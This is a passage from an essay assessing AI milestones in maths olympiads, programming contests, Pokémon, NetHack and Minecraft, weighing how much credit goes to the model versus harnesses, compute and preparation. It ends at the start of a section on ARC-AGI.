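Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the results awfully impressive but objected that nobody outside the companies knew how the systems worked. Without knowing why the systems did so much better than earlier models, Marcus and Davis saw little reason to assume that the techniques would help with other kinds of problems. They asked whether the training had made the models worse at anything else, and how much specialist knowledge and computation each solution had required. They also thought the clipped, muttering style of OpenAI's proofs suggested that the system was not a standard language model, which made them doubt how general it was.

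Tests of publicly available models provided some of the missing evidence. *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs language models on new competitions, gave the best of them slightly less than 40% of the points on the 2025 problems. Even these scores took a lot of computation. According to Epoch AI, MathArena took four answers per problem, each the winner of a knockout in which the model compared 32 of its own attempts, for a total of 128 attempts per problem.

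Marcus and Davis reported that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had got the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems by using a multi-step procedure. For two of the problems, Huang and Yang had included problem-specific hints. Public models were evidently closer to gold than their raw scores suggested, but they still needed a good deal of help.

The results also raised the question of whether anyone had met the IMO Grand Challenge. On the Lean community's discussion site, Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, said no one had, because DeepMind had not used Lean or released its model. Another participant suggested relaxing both rules because the IMO's own graders had now verified the proofs. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterwards. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who is interested in promoting Lean and similar tools, said the challenge was "absolutely"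 intended to require theorem provers and open-source methods.

The challenge was still open under the written proposal, although Selsam had predicted in 2021 that the committee would accept a win of this kind. The organisers had disagreed from the start about whether Lean was a way of checking the answers or part of the goal.

Lean entries were also hard to compare. Myers (2025), who had marked DeepMind's solutions the year before, published Lean versions of the 2025 problems and argued that companies should all use these or another agreed set. All five problems outside geometry asked contestants to determine something, so anyone translating them into Lean has to decide, for example, whether to include the answer in the statement. If the answer is included, the machine only has to find the proof.

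### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants scored 42, as did two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. These conditions addressed some of Tao's objections but did not limit computing power or contest-specific preparation.

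Both entries had plenty of such preparation. 钟 (2026) reported in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, that Huawei entered a system optimised for contests, not a general model. The system translated the problems into a formal representation itself, whereas people had done this for DeepMind in 2024. It also checked and revised long chains of reasoning, and used outside programs for algebra and for drawing geometric figures.

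Xiaohongshu's perfect score came from a branch of its dots-note-3.0 model running in an internal harness, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). The system generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. This corrected news reports that credited the score to a language model. Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), for example, reported that dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family, had solved all six problems and that the company planned to release it openly. People who download the released model do not get the full system that earned the score.

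Publicly available models were also scoring 42 at the time, so these results did not show that specialised systems were ahead again. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math, and said that all four got full marks. Cline, a company that makes a harness for AI agents, reports a more detailed test in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Each of the eight models received the problem, one instruction to submit its best complete solution, and a tool for submitting it.

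OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 at a cost of $3.23. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35 for $5.13. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored 30 for $0.12.

These results were unofficial. Two other AI models marked the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, much like Tao's team leader, and the prices it reports exclude the discarded attempts. Kimi K3 scored seven points lower in Cline's test than in Das's, so the conditions made a difference. However, Cline notes that other groups independently reproduced GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score.

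The DeepSeek result is the least secure. The model scored 30 points, and two fewer would have put it below the gold cutoff. It solved only three problems completely and earned the other nine points through partial credit, so it would have scored 21 under the Grand Challenge rules, which allow no partial credit. Its 30 points would also have been well short of gold in 2025, when the cutoff was 35.

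GPT-5.6 Sol's result supports much of what OpenAI had said a year earlier. A model that the public could use for almost anything solved the whole paper with no contest harness beyond a way to submit its answer. It was general in the second sense: one trained model did many tasks. This does not show that OpenAI's experimental 2025 model was equally general, and developers had certainly trained the 2026 models heavily on mathematics. But a user in 2026 no longer needed to know how a company had prepared a secret model, because the ordinary product could do the same work for a few dollars.

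### Research problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions and take hours, while research problems may take years. In 2025, Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal but being unable to help its research mathematicians. Marcus and Davis called a prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy".

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had found the answers but had not published them, so no model could have learned them in training.

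By August, OpenAI was reporting solutions to open problems. Willison (2026) described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* how an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem and published Lean versions of the work. AlphaProof could write only in Lean, whereas here Lean gave other people a way to check the results.

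No one can give a model solutions to an open problem, so undisclosed preparation matters less here than it did at the olympiad. But selection matters more, because a company can choose which problems to attempt and which attempts to announce. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving.

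## Programming contests: a specialised model, a general one and a specialised one again

Programming contests are easier to mark than mathematics olympiads. A server runs each contestant's program on hidden test cases, so nobody has to judge an argument or translate it into a formal language. Several companies that entered these contests have also published more about their methods than OpenAI and DeepMind did for the 2025 IMO. OpenAI has also reported how a specialised system and a more general model did on the same exam.

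### AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to perform competitively against human contestants. DeepMind first trained language models on 715 gigabytes of public code. These models could write simple programs but solved very few contest problems, so DeepMind fine-tuned them on past contest problems, along with people's correct and incorrect solutions. Each solution carried a label showing whether it was correct, and AlphaCode's input for every new problem included the label for a correct solution.

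For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Contest problems normally come with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, and AlphaCode discarded every program that got an example wrong, which removed about 99% of them. On roughly a tenth of the problems, no program passed. On many others, tens of thousands did, but the team allowed only ten submissions per problem.

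To choose the ten programs to submit, the system used a second model to generate more test inputs. Nobody knew the right outputs for these, but programs that give the same outputs on every input probably work the same way. The system grouped such programs into clusters and submitted one from each, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this worked because correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways.

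DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten contests held in December 2021 on Codeforces, a website that runs regular, rated programming contests. On average, 54.3% of entrants did better. AlphaCode's results depended heavily on how many programs it generated. On a set of practice problems, the best version solved 21.0% with a thousand programs per problem and 34.2% with a million. Much of the system was specific to contests, including the fine-tuning data and the filter, which needs example answers to work.

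### OpenAI's specialised entry in 2024

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. School students solve six problems in two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, split among subtasks, which are versions of the problem with different limits on the input, so a slow program may earn some points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

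OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe building it from o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They continued its reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and trained it to write its answers in the olympiad's format.

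The engineers also built an elaborate procedure around the model. They made a separate copy of the problem statement for each subtask, with the other subtasks removed, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each copy. The model then wrote further programs that produced random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. The procedure kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and stopped at 256 inputs. As in AlphaCode, it grouped programs into clusters if their outputs were identical on all of these inputs.

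Next came the ranking. Each program got a score $s(p)$ from a learned scoring function, with deductions for failing the example tests or the generated ones. A cluster $C$ then scored

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} s(p) - \lambda\, n_C,$$

where $n_C$ is the number of programs already submitted from that cluster and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each. Suppose one cluster averages 0.80, another averages 0.70, and the penalty is 0.15. The first submission comes from the first cluster. If it fails, that cluster drops to 0.65 and the second cluster gets the next turn. The engineers set the penalties by simulating the whole submission process on earlier olympiads, trying random values and keeping those that scored best.

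The procedure submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks. It also used solved subtasks to check programs for harder subtasks that included them, discarding any program that disagreed with the accepted solution on the easier inputs.

OpenAI's o1-ioi took the exam during the contest, with the same ten hours and 50 submissions as the students. It scored 213 points out of 600, ahead of about half of the contestants, while gold required about 360. If OpenAI had picked 50 programs at random, the average score would have been 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. If OpenAI could have submitted all 10,000 programs, the score would have been 362.14, just enough for gold. That is 206 points more than random selection, and the procedure gained just over a quarter of that difference.

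A score of 362.14 is a poor measure of what o1-ioi could do in a real contest, because it relies on the official grader to choose among the programs. It does show that the system's main weakness was picking out its best programs. OpenAI's results on Codeforces support this. The ordinary o1 was rated 1673, and extra training on programming raised this to 1807. A simple filter that rejected programs failing the example tests, much like AlphaCode's, raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from choosing among programs rather than from the extra training.

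### A general model on the same exam

El-Kishky and colleagues then gave the same six problems to o3, the successor to o1, with a much simpler procedure around it. It scored 395.64, well above the gold cutoff.

| | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a separate statement for each subtask | the original problem |
| Programs written | 10,000 per subtask | 1,024 per problem |
| Choice of 50 submissions | clusters, learned scores and tuned penalties | the 50 that had used the most computation |
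| Time of the test | during the contest | afterwards |
| Score | 213 | 395.64 |

During training, o3 had learned to do some of the selection work itself. When answers were hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct, then compared the two programs' results on small inputs. In one case it tested its solution on random strings of up to four letters before giving its answer. OpenAI's engineers had built the generated tests to do this job for o1-ioi, but nobody had programmed o3 to do it.

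El-Kishky and colleagues conclude that techniques learned in training "eliminated the need" for hand-engineered selection. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The test was retrospective, and a team that already has the problems can try several model versions or selection rules, whereas o1-ioi had one attempt. The o3 checkpoint was also later than the one tested on Codeforces and had fresher training data. That data ended before the exam, and a search found none of the exam problems in it, so the model had probably not seen the answers. The more recent data may still have helped with similar problems.

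o3 was a much stronger model than o1, and its advantage shows that further general training can improve results more than a clever procedure built around a weaker model. Such a procedure might still have helped o3, as its Codeforces results suggest. o3 reached a rating of 2724, within the top 200 active contestants, using a learned scoring function to rank more than a thousand programs for each problem. On one hard problem, only six of its 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct program about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked one first.

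So o3 did without most of the olympiad-specific engineering but still relied on writing many answers and choosing among them. It was general in the sense that one trained model does many tasks. The same line of models also improved at repairing real software. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from software projects, an early o3's success rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than o1's, with no specialised procedure for choosing answers.

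### The 2025 contests

For the following year's olympiad, OpenAI used several general reasoning models and trained none of them for the contest. Its entry scored 533.29 points and ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the best of the models was the one that had earned a gold-medal score at the IMO, entered without modification. A light harness used another model and a simple rule to pick the submissions. Brown suggested that within a year the model alone could beat any harness the team might build.

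This is better evidence of generality than the IMO result alone. One trained model had now done very well in two different contests, and the team had chosen it partly because it was strong outside mathematics in the team's own tests. But OpenAI did not disclose how many programs the models wrote or how much computation they used, and o1-ioi's scores show how much both matter.

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each team of three university students had one computer and five hours to solve 12 problems, and only programs that passed every hidden test counted. OpenAI's entry solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) reprinted a statement from OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that the company had trained no model for the ICPC and had used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The system received the problems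 in the same PDF as the teams. It could run its code but had no internet access.

GPT-5, which was already on sale to the public, solved 11 of the 12 problems. An experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The experimental model also chose which programs to submit, including GPT-5's, so the result doesn't show what GPT-5 would have scored alone. Still, a public product wrote solutions to as many problems as the best university team did, which is hard to explain by preparation for the ICPC.

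Google DeepMind's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems, including one that no university team solved. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) gives more detail about its preparation. The team had used reinforcement learning to train Gemini on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. In the contest, several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran tests, and improved their programs based on one another's attempts. These methods are useful beyond the ICPC, though they all suit problems where a computer can check the answer.

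As at the IMO, the organisers confirmed the solutions but did not examine the system. Lin and Cheng argue that designing drugs and microchips requires the same skills. A contest score is weak evidence for that, because the organisers have already stated the problem exactly, made sure that it has a solution, and written tests to check answers. Those steps make up much of the work of designing a drug.

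### Gold with an open-weight model

OpenAI's and DeepMind's contest entries were private systems. In October 2025, a team at NVIDIA reached the gold cutoff on the 2025 IOI problems with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, without training it further. The team put all its engineering into choosing among the model's answers. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) call the method GenCluster in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*.

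GenCluster starts much as o1-ioi did. It produces 5,000 programs for each subtask, runs them on generated test inputs, and groups those that behave alike into clusters. It then ranks the clusters in a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning in each cluster represents it, and the language model compares that program with the representatives of ten other clusters, chosen at random. GenCluster first submits programs from the clusters with the most wins.

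The result was 446.75 points, against a gold cutoff of 438.3. Random choice from the same programs scored 300.10, so the selection method added almost 150 points. Two simpler methods from earlier systems did no better than random choice. Submitting from the largest clusters first, as AlphaCode had, scored 299.87, because when a problem is so hard that almost every program is wrong, the largest cluster is usually wrong too. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, although a nearly identical rule, choosing the programs that used the most computation, had been enough for o3.

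The simple rule cannot have been the source of o3's success, since it did worse than chance with a different model. More likely, o3 wrote more correct programs to begin with, and its longer attempts were often those in which it had checked its work. For gpt-oss-120b, the engineers still had to supply much of that checking from outside the model.

GenCluster's medal came from a single run that scored only 8 points above the cutoff, and the team compared its selection methods on the same exam it used for the headline result. The method also uses a lot of computation. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the tournament took about as many. But the experiment isolates the effect of the harness unusually well, because the model stayed the same throughout.

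### NVIDIA's system at the 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA returned to the olympiad in August 2026 with a model fine-tuned for contests. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report on several systems in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, and only one of those systems achieved the most striking result.

The team started with Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large general model. To make Ultra-CC, the version tuned for programming, they collected 22,000 contest problems from the past two decades. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another company's open-weight model, wrote 477,642 solutions along with its reasoning, and the team trained Nemotron to imitate them. They then made a competition-specific version for the 2026 olympiad, trained on solutions from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that had done better than DeepSeek's model on the 2025 problems and had written shorter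 answers. They also stored this version's weights less precisely, which made it 3.7 times faster.

The table gives the share of the 600 points that each model earned on the 2025 problems without the harness and with only one attempt counted per subtask or problem.

| Model | Preparation by NVIDIA for contests | Single-attempt score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | none | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC | fine-tuned on DeepSeek's solutions | 50.7% |
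| Ultra-CC, competition version | fine-tuned on GLM's solutions | 59.4% |
| The same, compressed for speed | as used at the 2026 olympiad | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | none | 66.0% |

GLM-5.2 did better than every version of Ultra, although NVIDIA had done nothing to prepare it for the contests. On the ICPC problems it scored 65.7%, against 57.4% for Ultra-CC. Its own developers had no doubt trained it on a great deal of code. GLM-5.2 was the teacher model for both versions of Ultra-CC, and neither matched it. A company with access to GLM-5.2 would have had little reason to use Ultra-CC for a single attempt at a problem.

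The harness, GenCorrect, made the difference. In each round, the model writes 200 programs for a problem, and the harness submits ten that differ as much as possible. It then adds their scores and several earlier programs to the input for the next round, with instructions to pick one subtask that the model has not fully solved and concentrate on it. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. On the 2025 problems, Ultra-CC averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. GenCorrect uses the scores to improve later attempts, as students do, while GenCluster mostly left that information unused.

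Extra training helped the weaker models much more. A small Nemotron model rose from 130 points to 291 on a single attempt after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the large one, which had only fine-tuning, rose from about 273 to 304. The harness then added nearly 200 points to each score. Nemotron was far from meeting Brown's expectation that the model alone would beat any harness by now, though Brown was talking about OpenAI's models.

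At the 2026 olympiad, the competition version scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold cutoff was 361.12, and the best student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives Xu's score. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first AI system to beat the top contestant on an IOI exam. OpenAI's entry scored almost the same in 2025, but the best student that year scored 591.23.

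NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, and kept to the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access. This makes the test stronger than o3's retrospective one. But the run was unofficial, and the olympiad's organisers did not supervise it. The system also used up to 760 GPUs at once, and in its last round it wrote 1,000 programs for a problem instead of 200. Ficek and colleagues say that the system and the students did not have equal resources.

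The standard version of GenCorrect, run five times on the same problems after the contest, scored between 495.0 and 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The live result was about 14 points above that average but well inside the range, so it is unclear whether the last adaptations to the 2026 contest raised the score. Even without them, the system would probably have beaten the best student.

### What "general" means in NVIDIA's paper

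Ficek and colleagues call the standard version their "general" pipeline, meaning that they did not adapt it to one year's olympiad. By that standard o1-ioi would also be partly general, since most of its procedure would work in any contest with subtasks and a limit on submissions. Yet El-Kishky and colleagues present o1-ioi as the specialised system. In both papers "general" means less specialised than some alternative, but the alternatives differ.

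Ultra-CC was trained on solutions to thousands of contest problems, and GenCorrect's instructions assume that a problem has subtasks with separate scores. The invented crossword solver was built in much the same way, from a general language model fine-tuned on past puzzles and a search designed for one kind of contest. The method is general, though. NVIDIA applied it to a small model and a large one, and it also worked for the ICPC, where there was less room for improvement. The large model solved an average of 9.0 of the 12 ICPC problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving, probably because a pass or fail result gives it less information than a score for each subtask.

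The single-attempt scores of Nemotron-3-Ultra and GLM-5.2 are a better guide than the olympiad score of 535.4 to how these models will do on unfamiliar work. The single-attempt scores describe models that people can give any task, whereas the olympiad score shows what a skilled team with 760 GPUs could get from one of them on a task with an automatic grader. Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming.

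NVIDIA got a second medal-level result, in mathematics, from the same family of models. Its claim to generality is about the family, as the title of its *One Model Family, Two Gold-Level Results* (2026) indicates. The company fine-tuned Nemotron again for the mathematics olympiad, where the resulting system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

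## Pokémon and NetHack: who gets the credit for the harness

A harness in a programming contest mostly chooses among finished answers, but in a video game it is involved in every move. It captures the screen, adds whatever text its builder thinks the model needs, sends both to the language model, turns the reply into button presses, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. A long game also produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten or store the record of earlier play. An engineer can help the model at any of these steps, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much that help contributed to the result.

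Credit for the harness became a subject of public argument in 2025 because of Pokémon, a series of role-playing games. The player walks through towns, caves and forests, catches creatures, and wins badges by beating the leaders of eight gyms. A person takes about 25 hours to finish one game.

### Claude and Gemini in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it used the model's progress in Pokémon Red to show what it could do, and an Anthropic employee, David Hershey, streamed the game live. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, then started a similar stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. By April, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third of the actions, and some Google employees promoted this as a win.

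The two models were playing under quite different conditions. The Gemini column includes helpers that Zhang had added by June.

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | screenshot with coordinates; text giving its location, the walkable squares and its team | screenshot with a grid; more detailed text on objects, terrain and its team |
| Map | none supplied | text map of everywhere explored so far |
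| Getting around | a tool that walks to any square on the screen | its own route, or one planned by a helper, even across a whole map |
| Helper copies of the model | a critic that checks its notes | a route planner, a boulder-puzzle planner, and a critic that comments every 25 turns |
| Memory | summaries and a knowledge base | a summary about every 100 actions |
| Actions by April 2025 | about 215,000 | about 68,000, not counting roughly the first 48 hours |

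Zhang himself rejected the comparison on the project's question-and-answer page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), asking readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark because the models had different tools and received different information. He started the project because he thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

He did defend the map, arguing that language models could not yet build a map in their heads as people do when they play, and that the text map only made up for this. The same defence covers the text labels. Models of the time read Pokémon screens very badly, so their play without labels showed little about how well they could plan. Without a well-developed harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had trouble getting out of the bedroom where the game starts.

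This defence is weaker for the helpers. Zhang added the route planner on 14 April, while Gemini was stuck in a maze, and Gemini then solved it. He added the boulder planner for the puzzles in one late cave. Both were copies of Gemini that found answers by reasoning rather than by running a conventional program, but Zhang had noticed where the model was failing and built a helper for each place. He said his changes during the first run were general improvements, apart from one direct hint about talking to a character twice to get a key. He then restarted the game with the finished harness and planned no further interventions.

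The opposing view is that such a result measures the engineer and the model together. *When Agents Fail* (2026) argues that, for AI agents in general, a harness with a lot of task-specific support may be doing part of the task. It also warns that a harness too complicated for the model can hide abilities the model has.

### Completed games and a controlled comparison

Gemini 2.5 Pro first completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and its second run, with the finished harness, took about 406 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in August in 6,470 steps. Zhang's stream completed a difficult fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow the same month and Pokémon Crystal in November, and by early 2026 several newer models had completed Crystal and Pokémon Emerald. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can rank these results, because the projects used different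 games and harnesses and defined "step" and "action" differently.

In their own study, they try to separate the contributions of the model and the harness. They describe each system by what it sees of the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its own mistakes, and any fine-tuning. They then ran five leading models on one harness, and also tried standard coding harnesses such as Claude Code. The task was to play the opening of Pokémon Emerald, with 15 checkpoints ending at the first gym leader. The game kept running while the model thought, whereas the earlier streams had frozen it. They also held a public competition, which 22 teams entered and six finished.

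| Player | Time to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Competition winner (small trained networks) | 40 min |
| Average human | 1 h 22 min |
| Best language model entry in the competition | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash on the organisers' harness | about 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |
| Leading models with no harness | almost no progress |

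With the harness held fixed, the choice of model changed the completion time several-fold. Some of that difference comes from thinking speed, since the clock keeps running while a model thinks. Gemini 3 Flash took more actions than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but finished sooner. Without a harness, no model made much progress, and models in coding harnesses lost track of their progress. The harness and the model were both necessary, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

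In a second study two months later, *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started Gemini models on Pokémon Emerald with a minimal harness of screenshots, a text map of the visible area, and the game's buttons. In another version, a second copy of the same model regularly reviewed recent play for failures such as walking in circles, and rewrote the player's instructions, helpers, programs and notes without restarting the game.

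Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 98% of 31 checkpoints with the minimal harness, at a median cost of $215, and 100% with the self-rewriting harness, for $130. The much smaller Flash-Lite model completed 20% with the minimal harness but only 3% to 13% with the self-rewriting one. Because the self-rewriting harness helped one model and hurt the other, no fixed amount can be subtracted from a score as the harness's contribution.

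The 98% result also weakens the first study's conclusion that models needed a full harness to make any progress. That was true of the models Karten, Grigsby and colleagues tested, but a stronger model needed little more than a readable map.

### Screenshots alone

Anthropic went further when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, announcing that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, "with a minimal, vision-only harness". The model saw only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or other information from the game. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost.

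Qingze Hu tried to reproduce the result in July (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, 2026). Hu had examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots, although several were described that way. Hu's own 800-line harness sent the model one screenshot and its own notes each turn and let it press buttons. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with a summary the model wrote. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, for $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, so the replication covers only the opening. Hu estimated that the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars.

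Hu then read the model's reasoning and found that the model knew the plot. At turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it would need to collect an item called Oak's Parcel, which the game did not mention until turn 219. The notes also used the English names of towns, though the game was a Chinese fan translation. Hu had instructed the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Hu concluded that a clean input channel does not remove a model's prior knowledge.

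As a control, Hu ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which is set mainly in a different region. In 763 turns and three starts, the model never got past one early route. Hu concluded that Fable 5's fluency in FireRed depended on how well it remembered the game. The parcel is strong evidence that the model was using memory, because the name could not have come from the screen. The Crystal run is weaker evidence that memory explains the difference between the two games, because there was only one run of each, Crystal's opening may be harder for a model that reads ledges poorly, and guides to Crystal are also plentiful online.

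The harness had been defended as a substitute for human eyesight. Fable 5 no longer needed that substitute, but its result was still hard to interpret because its training had given it a different kind of help. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, that help was not designed for this test, which makes it broad preparation rather than task-specific engineering. Hu had no evidence either way on whether Anthropic had trained the model specially on FireRed.

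Knowing the story does not make a model play efficiently. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of play, to reach the first badge of Pokémon Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and xAI's Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames. A world record is a harsh standard, though, since the average human in the Emerald study also took more than four times as long as the top speedrunner.

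### NetHack: a harness that the model wrote

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back up, and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. The game generates a new dungeon for each playthrough, and death is permanent.

Hand-written programs played NetHack better than trained ones for a long time. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) report in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that in a 2021 competition, the median score of programs with hand-written rules was more than four times that of neural networks. Of the general language models tested in BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, averaging 1.57% on a scale where 0% is the starting point and 100% is ascension.

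A blogger named Kenny built a NetHack harness and tried various models on it, but they struggled. In January 2026, Kenny was convinced that a language model could win only if someone handcrafted the perfect harness for it. Eight months later, *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) described how GPT-6 Astra had built its own harness, with code that Kenny neither wrote nor read. Astra came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third, on 21 September, after 37,140 game turns. It played on Hardfought, a public server that keeps a record of each game, and Kenny believes this was the first NetHack win by a language model.

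Astra's harness added some structure to the text on the screen, let the model send several key presses together, handed tedious jobs to helper programs, and kept its memory in files. Zhang had given Gemini the same kinds of help. Kenny also calls the run open book, and the material available included the game's source code, which contains every rule exactly. But human enthusiasts read the code too, and it does not solve a problem Kenny had found, that models could explain a danger in NetHack perfectly well and then fail to act on the explanation.

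Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) were less impressed, writing in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that the wins by both hand-written bots and AI agents, including Astra's, had been narrow and had needed lucky dungeons and characters that suit beginners. Astra played one such character, a dwarven Valkyrie. One win in three attempts is too little to show that it could win regularly.

Ryan and his co-authors work for Antithesis, a company that sells bug-finding software, and their post promotes their own system. The system finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons, which is impressive, but its task is different from Astra's. A search program can abandon any line of play in which the character dies and try another, as AlphaGo did in its lookahead, while Astra had one life in each attempt. The company had also worked on NetHack, on and off, since its earliest days.

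### When the model does the engineering

A similar result came from Minecraft in October. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four copies of Google's model to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided the work among themselves, wrote 2,783 programs, and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, with 605 deaths. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives an estimated cost of $520.

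If task-specific engineering means human work aimed at one task, there was very little of it in either case. Yet the programs the models wrote are as specialised as anything in Deep Blue. A NetHack harness plays only NetHack, just as the chess engines that coding agents have written play only chess. Each case can correctly be described as general-purpose or task-specific, because a general model did the engineering and produced a specialised program.

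The first description is more useful for most purposes. Ben's complaint about the invented crossword solver was that its team would have to rewrite it if the organisers changed the rules. If the model can do the rewriting, the complaint loses its force. In the terms of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, adapting to each new game then takes computation instead of months of an engineer's work, which makes the resources used easier to measure. *AutoHarness* (2026) does this on a small scale for text games, using a program that writes the harnesses automatically. The harnesses made only legal moves after one learning step for a simple dice game and after 30 for a version of the board game Santorini.

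People still contributed much indirectly. The Minecraft agents controlled their players through Mineflayer, a library that other programmers wrote for Minecraft bots, and Astra had NetHack's source code. Both cases resemble Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an agent that downloads a chess engine. Minecraft and NetHack also have decades of guides between them, which a language model has probably read. So these wins show that a general model can now turn existing human knowledge of a game into a working player without anyone supervising the details. They are weaker evidence that it could play a game nobody has written about.

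Hu proposes testing the model on a Pokémon game with an altered map, where the remembered route would lead it astray. The harness can still matter in unfamiliar games. On a benchmark of such games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

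## ARC-AGI: a benchmark meant to discount preparation

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that François Chollet started in 2019 while working at Google. It includes the unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. With most milestones, people argue about a team's preparation after it reaches the target, but Chollet tried to build a test on which preparation would help little.

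### Intelligence as efficiency

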